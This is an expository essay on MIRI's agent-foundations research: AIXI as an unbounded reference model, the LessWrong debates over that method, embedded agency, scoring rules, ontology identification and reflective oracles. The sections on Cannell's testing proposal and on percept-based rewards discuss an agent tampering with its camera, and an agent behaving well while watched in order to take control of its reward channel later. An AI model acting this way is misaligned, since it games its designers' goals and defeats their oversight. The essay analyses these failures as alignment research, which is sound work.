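Soares sorted the field's open problems by whether anyone knew how to solve them with unlimited computing power. He thought most AI research was a search for practical ways to solve problems that researchers already knew how to solve by brute force. He called deep learning a powerful tool for problems of this kind that had been "wildly intractable" until a few years earlier. Such work makes AI more capable. MIRI would concentrate on problems that nobody knew how to solve even by brute force, which Soares thought mattered more for keeping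 capable systems aligned with human interests. AIXI helped distinguish the two kinds of problem because it showed how much brute force could do.

### From Poe to Deep Blue

Soares's main precedent for this method is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. Poe correctly argued that it was a hoax, and used his knowledge of stagecraft to explain how a person could hide inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other".

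In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play chess perfectly. It would follow every legal move and every reply until every possible game had ended, then work backwards from the results. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and it is lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. This turns choosing a move, which Poe thought no mechanism could do, into a search through a tree. No computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion almost half a century later, relied on shortcuts. Soares argues that someone with Poe's understanding was not ready to work on the shortcuts, because they did not yet know what the shortcuts were meant to approximate.

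AIXI's formula searches a similar tree, as Hutter noted when he compared it to game-playing programs. Soares writes that Hutter and Shane Legg, co-inventor of the Legg-Hutter measure, "seem to endorse this approach". Their work can be read as a brute-force solution to every reinforcement learning problem, as Shannon's was for chess. Soares adds that the founders of DeepMind listed the completion of Legg's thesis among four signs that it was time to work on artificial general intelligence. Legg was one of those founders, which weakens this evidence, but it does show that at least some people who build AI saw an uncomputable theory as a reason to start building. Soares says that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI, just as Deep Blue did not compute the full tree of chess.

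Soares's other precedents include Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation that proved useful once there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability exact foundations after centuries in which philosophers and mathematicians had reasoned their way into paradoxes. Soares places Hutter's question, how an agent would ideally maximise reward in any environment, at the same level of generality as Kolmogorov's question about uncertainty. He concludes from these precedents that people are fairly good at laying theoretical foundations decades in advance, but he doesn't count failed attempts at such foundations. Chess is also an unusually favorable example. Its rules were settled long before Shannon, so everyone agreed what a solution had to do, whereas much of the diamond problem is specifying what the program should look for.

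### The rolling sphere

The best-known defence of AIXI as a reference model is the encyclopedia entry *AIXI*, in which Yudkowsky and Muhia call it "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". The phrase refers to introductory physics, where students work out how an ideal ball rolls before they deal with real ones. Yudkowsky and Muhia accept that AIXI is unrealistic, but hold that nobody can understand more complicated cases without being able to picture this one. They also say that, to a first approximation, it could solve every ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilisation could solve. Arbital, a reference site, has the same text under the same title and files it under the "methodology of unbounded analysis". The site's summary of that method, much like Soares's, is that there is a critical distinction between what people know how to do with unlimited computing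 power and what they don't.

The comparison suits AIXI's unlimited computing power better than its separation from the world. Limiting the computing power is a bit like adding friction to the ball, because the agent performs worse but the ideal still describes what it is aiming for. Removing the separation can change the task itself, and an ideal that leaves out what the task depends on is a poor guide to it. In the Precommitment game, AIXItl ends with $1 however large its limits are, so bringing it closer to the ideal doesn't help.

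Soares's method needs unlimited computing power but not AIXI's separation of agent from environment. AIXI includes that separation because Hutter's exact statement of the problem depends on it, and the critics wanted to remove it while keeping the exactness. The exactness also helps people agree about AIXI's failures. Cyan came round to the critics' view by trying to write out the program AIXI would need. Defenders of a vaguer theory of intelligence would have had more room to say that it was never meant to exclude such a program.

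### Does unlimited computing power raise the wrong questions?

The comments on *MIRI's Approach* include strong criticism of the method. Jacob Cannell, who wrote on LessWrong about machine learning and the brain, suggested that a great deal of computing power might make the problem harder, because a researcher who has it is tempted to have the agent project its model of the world far into the future. The possible futures then multiply until it is almost impossible to say which are good. Cannell argued that children don't face this problem because they start with a small model of the world and extend it together with their values.

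Soares replied that if you have lots of computing power "you can always just... not use it", so at worst the extra power makes the problem no easier. He agreed that an agent inside its world can't project its model forward without limit.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, granted that extra power might not make the problem literally harder, but thought that assuming it might still direct attention to the "wrong parts of the search space". Sotala's example was Soares's question about models with many levels. An agent with AIXI's resources can keep a single true model and derive every prediction from its lowest level, so it makes sense to ask what the agent should do when it learns that the true model has no carbon atoms among its basic parts. A real agent lacks the resources to do this. It switches between rough and detailed models as the task requires, and it builds the detailed ones around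 features that already matter to its goals. Sotala wrote that for this agent the original question "isn't even coherent".

Sotala thought part of the problem would remain. Somebody would still have to ensure that the right pattern of particles in the detailed model matches "carbon atom" in the rough one, and that the agent's goals refer to the same thing whichever model it is using. But Sotala expected that anyone building general intelligence would have to solve this and would do so by experiment. If so, the problem fails one of Soares's own filters, since ordinary AI research would solve it anyway. Soares didn't reply to this comment, but he had described people as never certain that their lowest level is the real one, which differs from the idea of a single true model.

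A different commenter gave a case in which unlimited computing power does make a problem harder. Suppose two agents with unlimited computing power each try to predict the other. Neither can do so by simulating the other, because the simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself. The commenter thought that assuming unlimited resources produces "a bunch of paradox theorems", and preferred to start with finite agents and see what happens as their resources grow. Soares's reply to Cannell doesn't answer this objection, because an agent can leave its own computing power unused but can't make the other agent do the same. The critics didn't see this difficulty as a reason to abandon unbounded agents, and some of them later worked on it.

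### Approximation and experiment

Cannell also complained more broadly that MIRI's method reflects an old style of computer science in which researchers look for exact solutions. Cannell compared modern machine learning to computer graphics, where engineers build a system from many approximations, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. They find new techniques by intuition and test them, because the trade-offs are too complicated to prove much about. On this view, a theory of intelligence that ignores resource use leaves out the main thing. Cannell noted that the human brain runs on about ten watts, and wanted to measure intelligence per unit of resources. AIXI was useful "as a thought model", but LessWrong gave it far more attention than machine learning researchers did.

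Soares answered that MIRI wasn't looking for exact solutions. Even AIXI, which is large enough to consider every possible environment, never works out its own exactly. He would happily accept an answer full of statistical modelling, and would be astonished by one without it. To him, knowing how to do something in principle meant knowing what kind of procedure would do it, and an approximate method could show that too. A commenter called Squark said more sharply that Cannell had confused two separate distinctions, because theory need not be exact and computer scientists have proved a good deal about approximate algorithms.

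Soares's best argument was historical. In the 1970s, researchers built "expert systems", which reasoned from hand-written databases of facts using many improvised rules. Their builders could have said, as Cannell did, that the world is uncertain, exact solutions are out of reach, and the interesting systems are too complicated to analyse. Soares argued that they would have been wrong, because they lacked tools that Judea Pearl and others later developed, called probabilistic graphical models. These are diagrams in which points represent uncertain facts and links show which facts bear directly on which others. A program can use such a diagram to update many beliefs at once by the rules of probability. Soares said these models replaced a whole class of improvised solutions, and he thought AI still lacked other tools of the same importance.

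Cannell replied that graphical models "hardly swept the field". He said they took over in a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while improvised expert systems dominated robotics, computer vision, speech recognition and many other areas for decades, and neural networks were finally replacing those systems in most areas. Even if Cannell is right, Soares's example still shows that researchers can think their field is bound to stay messy when it is really missing an idea, because one clear case is enough to show that. But Soares also meant the example to suggest that the next advance would come from a missing idea of this kind, and Cannell's version of the history makes that less likely.

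Cannell also proposed an alternative approach to safety, in which developers could test about a hundred childlike machines, copy the safest designs, and repeat as the machines became more capable. One reply was that developers would first need a definition of "safe" under which evidence from weak machines still holds for strong ones. Squark compared the plan to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who invented condoms. Another commenter, Manfred, pointed out that a machine that depends on its makers has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so good behaviour in the tests is weak evidence about what it will do later. Cannell proposed running the tests inside simulated worlds so that the machines would not know they had makers, but Manfred doubted that the results would carry over to a world with more possible actions.

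### The programmer from the future

To find out where they disagreed, Soares asked Cannell to imagine meeting a programmer from the future who knows how to build artificial general intelligence, and asking how the system models the world at many levels. Soares strongly expected that the programmer would explain how to set the system up, what to feed it, and how it goes on to discover general relativity. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer not to know, and to say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

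Cannell answered that the programmer would describe a collection of neural networks, many of them brainlike, and would have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing". A third commenter, David Krueger, thought this too hopeful. Krueger wrote that researchers understood their training methods fairly well but not the solutions those methods produced, which were becoming more opaque.

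The big neural net was the right guess about capability. Another commenter in the same thread wrote that nobody sincerely believed superintelligence built out of deep neural networks was around the corner. A decade later, someone replied that this was "deeply ironic to read in 2025". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes models at the AI company Anthropic that are neural networks of this sort. The newest are much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and nobody had to build a multi-level Solomonoff induction before developing them.

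Understanding has come more slowly. Lindsey writes that the Anthropic team once aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the past year has moved towards work that could help with safety within about eighteen months. Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where a preliminary audit of one language model suggests that roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined have one main job. A 2023 project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. Even if they are right, knowing what most neurons respond to falls well short of the walkthrough that Soares imagined, in which the programmer can explain how the system comes to discover physics.

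These results count against Soares's expectation about the programmer, but they fit his division between problems fairly well. Training adjusts a network until its outputs score well, and he thought researchers could already use brute force to solve tasks that come with a score. The diamond problem arises when no score is available. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. If a neuron for diamond were equally easy to find, a programmer could point to it, which is part of what Soares wanted. The programmer would still need to know whether the neuron kept responding to diamond after the network's representation of atoms changed.

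## How did Soares and Fallenstein reuse AIXI's way of stating a problem?

Soares's games showed that AIXItl can do badly when it is inside its world, but they left open what problem a better agent would be solving. Soares tried to state that problem in his 2015 report, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. It was the fifth of six reports explaining MIRI's research agenda, according to the institute's announcement, *New report*. One of the two problems is naturalized induction, and the other is how an agent can achieve its goals from inside the universe it is learning about. For each, Soares starts from a problem that Solomonoff or Hutter had solved for an agent outside its universe, breaks the problem statement into parts, and looks for a replacement for each part.

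Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact statement of the problem a practical system is meant to solve, partly because researchers could start on it at once, whereas nobody can explain why a practical system works before it exists. They also expected machines to take over some of the research. Someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference could tell a capable machine to look for better approximations to it. Without probability theory, that person could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have no exact standard for judging the answer.

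Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formula that scores how well an agent would do in the real world. In a footnote to their agenda, they offer the Legg-Hutter measure as a preliminary answer and call it "the type of formalization we are looking for", but warn that it makes several simplifying assumptions. The footnote also appears in an earlier version of the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014).

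### The form they borrowed

A problem statement of this type specifies which environments an agent might face, how to score the agent in each one, and how much weight each environment gets in the total score.

In Solomonoff's problem, as Soares restates it, an environment is any Turing machine $M$ that prints bits one after another and never goes back to change them. An agent $A$ is a function that takes the bits so far and returns the probability that the next one is a 1. Its score in one environment is

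$$S_M(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{\lceil M\rceil} \big[M_t \log A_t + (1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big]$$

Here $M_t$ is the bit that $M$ prints on turn $t$, $A_t$ is the agent's probability for a 1 on that turn, and $\lceil M\rceil$ is the last turn on which $M$ prints anything, which may be infinite. Since $M_t$ is either 1 or 0, one of the two terms always vanishes, and the other is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the true bit. A perfect predictor scores 0, and everyone else scores less. The total over all environments is

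$$SI(A) = \sum_{M\in\mathcal{T}} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all such machines and $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits it takes to specify $M$.

The weights determine what kind of agent scores best. If one environment had all the weight, the best agent would have that environment written into it and wouldn't need to learn. When the weight is spread over every computable environment, an agent must learn in order to score well. Halving the weight for each extra bit in an environment's program favors agents that prefer simple explanations.

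Stated this way, the problem leads directly to Solomonoff's solution. Suppose that three quarters of the remaining weight belongs to machines that print a 1 next, and the rest to machines that print a 0. An agent that answers 0.75 gets an average score of −0.56, using natural logarithms. Answering 0.5 gets −0.69, answering 0.9 gets −0.65, and answering 1 risks a score of minus infinity. The best answer is always the share of weight on machines that print a 1 next, which is what Solomonoff induction outputs.

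Soares admits in a footnote that the score may not converge. An agent that answers 0.5 forever loses 0.69 on every turn, so its score is minus infinity in any environment that never stops. He still considers the score useful for comparing agents, and anyone who wants a finite score can stop counting after a fixed number of turns.

Hutter's problem keeps the weights and lets the environments respond to actions. For Soares, the new insight is in the scoring. If $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that agent $A$ receives in environment $M$, the Legg-Hutter measure is

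$$LH(A) = \sum_{M\in\mathcal{T}_r} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, R_M(A)$$

The set $\mathcal{T}_r$ contains only the environments whose total reward stays between 0 and 1 whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter had already used this layout in *Universal Intelligence*. They begin with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turn it into a formula by choosing a measure of success, a set of environments and a way to weight those environments. They also give reasons for each choice, and some of those reasons matter for what Soares did next.

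They chose a reward signal after rejecting two other ways of giving an agent a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would be too hard for most agents to follow, since it doesn't work well even with a dog. They capped the total reward instead of discounting later rewards. With a 5% discount per turn, an agent hardly plans more than 20 turns ahead, and whatever the limit, some task requires planning further.

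They added up scores over many environments partly to allow for luck. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, and the player wins the note by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has settled on yes, and on that turn the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. One such game should not make that player count as more intelligent, and it has little effect on a total in which simple environments count most.

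| | Solomonoff's problem | Hutter's problem | The embedded agent's problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible environments | Every program that prints bits | Every program that turns actions into percepts and pays a total reward between 0 and 1 | Worlds that contain the agent, with no definition of "contain" |
| Score in one environment | Sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the true bits | Total reward | How far the agent achieves its goals, with no way to read this off a model of the world |
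| Weight of an environment | Halves with each extra bit | Halves with each extra bit | More for simpler worlds, with no agreed measure of simplicity |

Soares considers AIXI a full solution to Hutter's problem, apart from minor quibbles. If real agents faced that problem, he writes, "the problem of general intelligence would be reduced to one of approximating AIXI". In the rest of his report, he explains why real agents don't face it.

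### Which worlds contain the agent?

Solomonoff and Hutter could use one list of environments for every agent, because the agent was never part of the environment. Soares finds it strange to score an embedded agent on that list, since almost none of the machines on it contain the agent's algorithm. He suggests using only the machines that do. This requires defining what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm, and he reports that intuitions about this "have been difficult to formalize".

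A definition of what counts as the agent can be too strict or too loose. If it requires an exact copy of the agent's code, it excludes the same algorithm compiled for a different chip. If it accepts any translation between physical states and steps of the algorithm, almost anything counts as the agent, even a clock, because a complicated enough translation can do all the computing itself. Soares and Fallenstein raise a related problem in the agenda's discussion of decision theory, where an agent plays against a copy of itself. They ask whether the opponent is still a copy if it runs the algorithm in another programming language, or if it does the same thing only 98% of the time.

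Scores are also harder to compare if the list of worlds depends on the agent. The Legg-Hutter measure tests every agent in the same worlds. If each agent were instead tested only in the worlds that contain it, a program that needs an enormous computer would be tested only in worlds that have one, and those worlds might be easier for any agent to do well in. Its higher score would then be weak evidence that it was more intelligent.

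The list must also include the real universe. Soares notes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, seems computable to any finite precision, but that physics once looked Newtonian. He wants a definition of ideal learning that doesn't assume present-day physics is correct, because a machine might do better science than its programmers.

Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection in *Universal Intelligence*. They argue that no known physical law is uncomputable, and that if someone discovered an uncomputable process, theorists could extend their model of computation and define a new measure on top of it. In the meantime, an agent that copes with computable worlds would probably do well, since computable theories have described everything so far with great accuracy. This is a good reply for people who expect to be around to revise the measure, but it helps less with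 a machine that discovers such a process itself while running on a prior that rules out uncomputable processes. Still, this is the least urgent difficulty with the list, because even if the universe is a Turing machine, Soares needs to pick out the machines that contain the agent.

In the comments on his LessWrong announcement of the report, Soares wrote that he would count it as progress if someone defined a set of universes, and a rule for embedding agents in them, that could be used to test agents on tasks where their physical form matters.

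### A predictor that gives itself probability zero

Solomonoff's method works by being larger than its environment. Soares objected that a time-limited version of the method excludes any world that contains it, and this objection holds however high the limit is.

Suppose a predictor considers only programs of $l = 20$ bits that run for at most $t = 1{,}000$ steps per turn. There are about a million programs of that length, so running each for up to 1,000 steps takes roughly a billion steps per turn. A universe that computes this predictor has to carry out those billion steps between one observation and the next. That is far over the limit of 1,000, so the predictor gives that universe probability zero. Raising $t$ to a billion would bring that universe within the limit, but the predictor would then need about $10^{15}$ steps per turn, and a universe that computes the new predictor would again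 be too slow.

Brute force makes the gap enormous, but a cleverer method would not close it. Hutter notes that no measure computable within a given time is universal for all the measures computable within that time. To see why, suppose that a predictor needs only $t$ steps per turn and somehow learns every environment that runs about that fast. An environment could run the predictor, check which bit gets the higher probability, and print the other one, all in only a few more than $t$ steps. The predictor would never give the true bit more than even odds, so it would lose at least 0.69 on every turn and never learn this environment.

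A predictor that gives the true world probability zero can sometimes still predict well. If it is predicting the readings of a thermometer in a distant city, it may do very well using a short, fast program that fits the readings, even though that program leaves out the computer on which the predictor runs. The omission matters when the observations depend on the predictor's own computation, as in the environment that prints whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. Soares proves that the predictor can't represent the truth about its world, a weaker result than showing that it predicts badly.

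Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about environments it cannot compute. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this kind of reasoning, which he and Fallenstein call logical uncertainty. They illustrate it with a box with one chute going in, two coming out, and a complicated contraption inside. Ordinary probability can express doubt about which contraption is in the box. But it assumes that anyone who knows the contraption also knows where a ball dropped in will come out, and a reasoner with limited time might have the full blueprint and still not know. An embedded agent is in this position with respect to its whole universe. In 2015 Soares thought a version of Solomonoff induction that reasons this way might be possible, but he knew of no satisfactory theory to base it on.

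### How much should each world count?

Soares says least about the weights. He thinks they should favour simple worlds, because reality seems simple, but warns that simplicity may be hard to define for a set of "possible realities". If those realities are not programs, their simplicity cannot be measured by length in bits.

The weights are a problem even if every possible world is a program. A very short program can run all other programs by running each for a few steps in turn. Every computable agent is somewhere in that program's history, so a rule based only on length would give the program a large weight for every agent. But the program makes no definite prediction about what an agent will see next unless one also specifies where the agent is in that history, which takes more bits. Solomonoff didn't have this problem because he treats a program's whole output as what the predictor sees.

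Soares hoped that the right weights would also show how much an agent should infer from its own existence. If one world contains a million copies of the agent and another contains only one, it isn't obvious whether the agent should consider the first world more likely.

Two earlier proposals left this part to the user. Soares points out that Orseau and Ring's measure of intelligence for embedded agents requires someone to supply a probability distribution that already expresses their beliefs about the world. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, a post Soares listed as further reading, defines weights, but only after someone provides a starting model of the universe with the agent in it.

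### What counts as doing well?

Solomonoff's scoring rule makes sense because the predictor has no effect on the bits it predicts. An embedded predictor can affect those bits, so under the same rule a robot could earn a nearly perfect score by covering its camera and predicting darkness from then on. Soares asks whether an agent should get credit for making its surroundings easier to predict, or for building new sensors, and says that Solomonoff's problem contains no answer. Even defining a "turn" or an "observation" takes work when the agent's boundary can move.

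An agent also needs a way to compare what it does with what it could have done. Hutter's input and output channels provide this automatically, but a commenter called Pentashagon suggested doing without them. AIXI would have no official actions and would run on a computer whose operation had side effects, such as heat. It would recognise this computer inside its hypotheses, predict the side effects of different choices, and produce the side effects that led to the most reward.

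Soares replied that AIXI without actions is just a Solomonoff inductor. It would update its hypotheses on each turn and then do nothing, so it would never learn to manage its heat. He liked the set-up as a way to study the problem and compared it to Orseau and Ring's, but it would still need a distribution over environments. It also blurred the difference between predicting what will happen when a given machine runs, which an observer can do, and knowing what would happen if the machine carried out a different computation than it actually does. The agent needs the second kind of knowledge to make a choice, and there was no good general definition of what would happen in that case.

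### Rewards for what the agent sees

Soares also has an objection to Hutter's scoring that would apply even if the agent were outside its world. Suppose an agent watches the world through a camera and gets a reward only while there are smiling human faces on its screen. Its designers want people to be happy. The agent could cheer people up, or it could tape a photograph of a smiling crowd in front of the lens. The total $R_M(A)$ depends only on the percepts, so the two plans yield the same reward for as long as the picture on the screen is the same. If cheering people up takes fifty turns and putting up the photograph takes two, the photograph starts to yield reward 48 turns earlier.

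Better sensors make cheating harder but don't remove the reason to cheat. Soares compares the result to a Potemkin village, one of the fake villages that an official is said to have built to impress Catherine II of Russia. A reward-maximizing agent pursues its designers' real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward, and he thinks it nearly impossible to guarantee this. Punishing the agent for tampering has the same weakness as Xia's plan to train AIXI away from cliffs, because the agent can behave well while people are watching and look for a way to take control permanently. An agent that scores high on the Legg-Hutter measure is therefore likely to be very good at seizing its own input channel.

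A commenter called benjyhirsch defended the measure. Any agent must ultimately decide on the basis of what it has observed, so the measure could include a value function $V$ that turns each history of observations and actions into a reward:

$$\sum_{M\in\mathcal{T}} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, R_{M,V}(A)$$

On this view, if the agent that tapes up a photograph gets a high score, the designers chose the wrong $V$, and it makes no sense to call the agent ineffective. Another commenter disagreed, because the agent had destroyed information it could have used to learn more about what was valuable.

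Soares did not object to the formula, but he thought it only moved the difficulty into $V$. Someone who wants diamond needs a $V$ that takes raw observations, infers the state of the world behind them, including what the agent will do, and measures how much diamond it contains. "But that's not a value function, that's most of an AGI!" he wrote.

Benjyhirsch was right about the measure as Legg and Hutter defined it. Reward is the only goal in their framework, and an agent that gets it with a photograph has achieved that goal. Soares's objection applies when designers use the measure to describe what they want to build, which is how the agenda proposed to use a metric of this type.

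Legg and Hutter had seen part of this difficulty. While defending their cap on total reward, they acknowledged in *Universal Intelligence* that reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment. They wrote that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to do the interpreting. If the agent had complete control over its rewards, their framework would become meaningless, because a perfect agent would simply give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. They thought it was enough for their purposes to treat the goal system as part of the environment. The environment then gives the correct rewards by definition, so their framework does not address how a goal system could recognise what is happening in the world.

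### Finding the goal inside the model

That question, the problem of ontology identification, is unavoidable once the score depends on what actually happens. Soares met it in the diamond example. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein divide it into two questions. Given a goal expressed in one set of terms and a model of the world built in another, how can the terms of the goal be located in the model? And what types of model make this possible?

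Soares and Fallenstein's question about types of model means that the score and the list of environments, which Solomonoff could settle separately, now have to fit each other. Solomonoff could choose Turing machines for their generality because his score needs only the bits they print. If the score requires looking inside the model and counting carbon atoms, generality is not enough, and a set of models with more visible structure might be a better choice even if it contains fewer worlds.

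De Blanc (2011) raised this problem before the agenda was written, arguing in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent whose goal loses its meaning when its model changes must repair the goal before it can plan. In Soares's report, the person scoring the agent has the same difficulty, because a metric that counts diamond must work for every world on the list, including those whose physics nobody expected. Soares writes that atoms should correspond to something in an accurate quantum model, much as water corresponds to something in an atomic model, but he warns that the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. For example, someone counting water in the atomic model would have to decide whether to count steam and damp clay.

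### How much of the borrowing is substantive?

Soares presents Solomonoff's and Hutter's work as problems that were stated and then solved, but he also notes that each of them originally posed his problem in terms of the solution. The formula $SI$ is a reconstruction. The Legg-Hutter measure came seven years after AIXI, and *Universal Intelligence* says that the measure is based on AIXI. Soares and Fallenstein were trying to state the problem before finding the solution, so Solomonoff and Hutter are weaker precedents for their plan than the report suggests. Solomonoff's and Hutter's work does show that an exact theory of this kind can produce useful tools such as Kolmogorov complexity, but not that an incomplete problem statement will lead anyone to the theory.

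The notation is also mostly presentation. Soares writes out $S_M$, $SI$, $R_M$ and $LH$ in full, but he has no formula for an embedded agent because he could not define the terms it would need.

More importantly, Soares took from AIXI his standard for an acceptable answer. He accepts that the missing answers would be "impractical at best and almost certainly uncomputable", which AIXI had already made respectable. But he expects any proposal to supply a set of worlds, a score and a set of weights. He applied this test to people on his own side of the argument, so he could say exactly what was missing from Orseau and Ring's definition and from Pentashagon's suggestion, although he was sympathetic to both. Bensinger's proposal for bridge hypotheses, by contrast, had no mathematics that anyone could check in this way.

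Soares and Fallenstein also kept Hutter's idea that simpler worlds should count for more. They write that the Legg-Hutter measure gave insight into the ideal prior for an agent outside its world, and that a full statement of naturalized induction could do the same for an agent inside its world.

The borrowed form may also have brought in some of the dualism they wanted to remove. $SI(A)$ and $LH(A)$ are scores for a function, which anyone can plug into one environment after another without changing it. An embedded agent, however, is a physical part of a particular world. The box that destroys its prizes when the agent runs hot shows that no score for the function alone can be right. A score for the program would be better, but the heat also depends on the hardware, which is part of the world. Soares recognises this when he asks how to locate an agent in its environment, yet he still wants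 a metric that assigns one number to each algorithm. Calculating that number would require deciding how much of the machine to carry over from one world to the next, and any such decision separates the agent from its environment.

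## Can AIXI be changed so that its world may contain agents as powerful as itself?

Soares could not write a formula for an agent inside its world. Orseau and Ring had published one in 2012, but the user has to supply a description of the world. Fallenstein and Soares built on that formula in 2014. In 2015, Fallenstein and several collaborators returned to AIXI. They kept the way it learns and acts, but changed its hypotheses so that they could include agents as powerful as the agent itself.

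### An agent that its world computes

In Orseau and Ring's model, the agent is a stretch of the environment's memory, and $\pi_t$ is whatever that stretch contains at time $t$. A distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of each next content, given everything so far. A function $u$ assigns a utility between 0 and 1, and the factors $\gamma_t$ discount later times. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

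and the best agent is the first program $\pi_1$, of at most $l$ bits, that leads to the highest value.

AIXI's formula alternates maximums with sums because AIXI chooses again on every turn. Orseau and Ring's formula has one maximum, over the first program, followed only by sums, because the environment computes everything after that. They conclude that only those who write the first program make a genuine choice. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells and receives utility for as long as one pattern in it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns can come in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and no fixed boundary separates it from the rest of the grid.

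This definition handles the Precommitment game easily. The best first program for Rob's computer fills the registers as Omega demands, because the formula counts everything a program brings about, including the effects of being read. But the formula doesn't show how such a program would reason. Orseau and Ring note that an agent working out the effects of its own actions performs a self-referential computation. They avoid this difficulty by ranking programs from outside, so the top-ranked program may or may not be able to reason about itself. They also admit that they know very little about $\rho$, which stands for the universe.

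*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that must itself establish that whatever it becomes will behave well, whereas AIXI's formula assumes that its later selves will maximize expected reward. Fallenstein and Soares's agent makes one observation and chooses one action, which determines both its effect on the world and the program it runs next, so rewriting itself is an action like any other. The model also assigns a probability and a utility to the boundary between agent and world breaking down before the next turn, which AIXI's formula does not.

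The agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. It accepts an alternative only if there is a proof, supplied with the suggestion, that the alternative is at least as good as the default. To treat self-modification exactly, Fallenstein and Soares gave up AIXI's account of learning. Their agent starts with a definition of the expected utility of each action after each observation, and this definition contains nearly everything the agent believes about the world.

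The agent runs into trouble when it considers a successor that works the same way. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, those axioms would have to prove their own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only inconsistent axioms of this kind can do that. Fallenstein and Soares use the example of a button to show what would happen if the agent trusted its successor too much. The agent wants someone to press the button eventually, and can press it now or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. Waiting looks safe, and the same reasoning applies on every later turn, so the agent never presses the button.

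An agent that uses the standard axioms of set theory presses the button at once, because it can't prove that its successor is trustworthy. For the same reason, it can't justify even harmless changes to its own code. One partial solution is a stack of axiom systems, each of which proves that the one below is sound. An agent that starts on level seven can then rewrite itself seven times. Another solution uses an endless series of systems, so the agent can keep rewriting itself, but this works only for a limited class of claims, such as the claim that the machine will never destroy the world, which a computer could check separately for each point in time.

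Fallenstein and Soares expected problems of this type to affect future systems even if those systems did not reason by formal proof. But their agent starts with a model of the world, so it could not help with naturalized induction. They needed a theory of learning for that, which AIXI provided.

### Why Solomonoff induction is not one of its own hypotheses

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because it has to identify the programs that run forever without printing anything more. This requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. A world containing Solomonoff induction would also need a halting oracle, and no ordinary program has one, so that world is not among the hypotheses Solomonoff induction considers.

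Adding programs with halting oracles to the list doesn't help. A halting oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, so the predictor would need a stronger oracle for the new ones, and a world containing this stronger predictor would still be missing from the list. Even if stronger oracles are added repeatedly, the predictor stays one level above every world it considers, just as a time-limited predictor always needs more steps than the worlds within its limit.

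In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) consider a less demanding device. If a program outputs a bit, the device reports that bit, and if the program runs forever, the device may report either bit. The device has to work for programs that use it, so that a predictor equipped with it could consider worlds that also contain it. But a program could query the device about its own output and then output the opposite. Whatever the device reports about this program is wrong, so no such device can exist.

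### An oracle that may answer at random

The way out is to ask about probabilities and let the device answer some questions at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle $O$ for programs that can flip coins and consult $O$. A question to it names a program $M$, an input $x$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is reflective if it meets two conditions for every question:

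$$P[M^O(x)=1] > p \;\Rightarrow\; P[O(M,x,p)=1]=1$$

$$P[M^O(x)=0] > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; P[O(M,x,p)=0]=1$$

Here $M^O$ is the program $M$ running with access to the oracle. If $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.7 and no for every $p$ above it. At exactly 0.7 neither condition applies, so the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. If a program might never stop, the conditions leave the answer open for a range of $p$. For example, if $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, that range is from 0.3 to 0.5.

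The contrary program now causes no contradiction. It asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and outputs the opposite of the answer:

$$M^O = 1 - O(M, 0.5)$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The program outputs 1 whenever the oracle answers 0, so it outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

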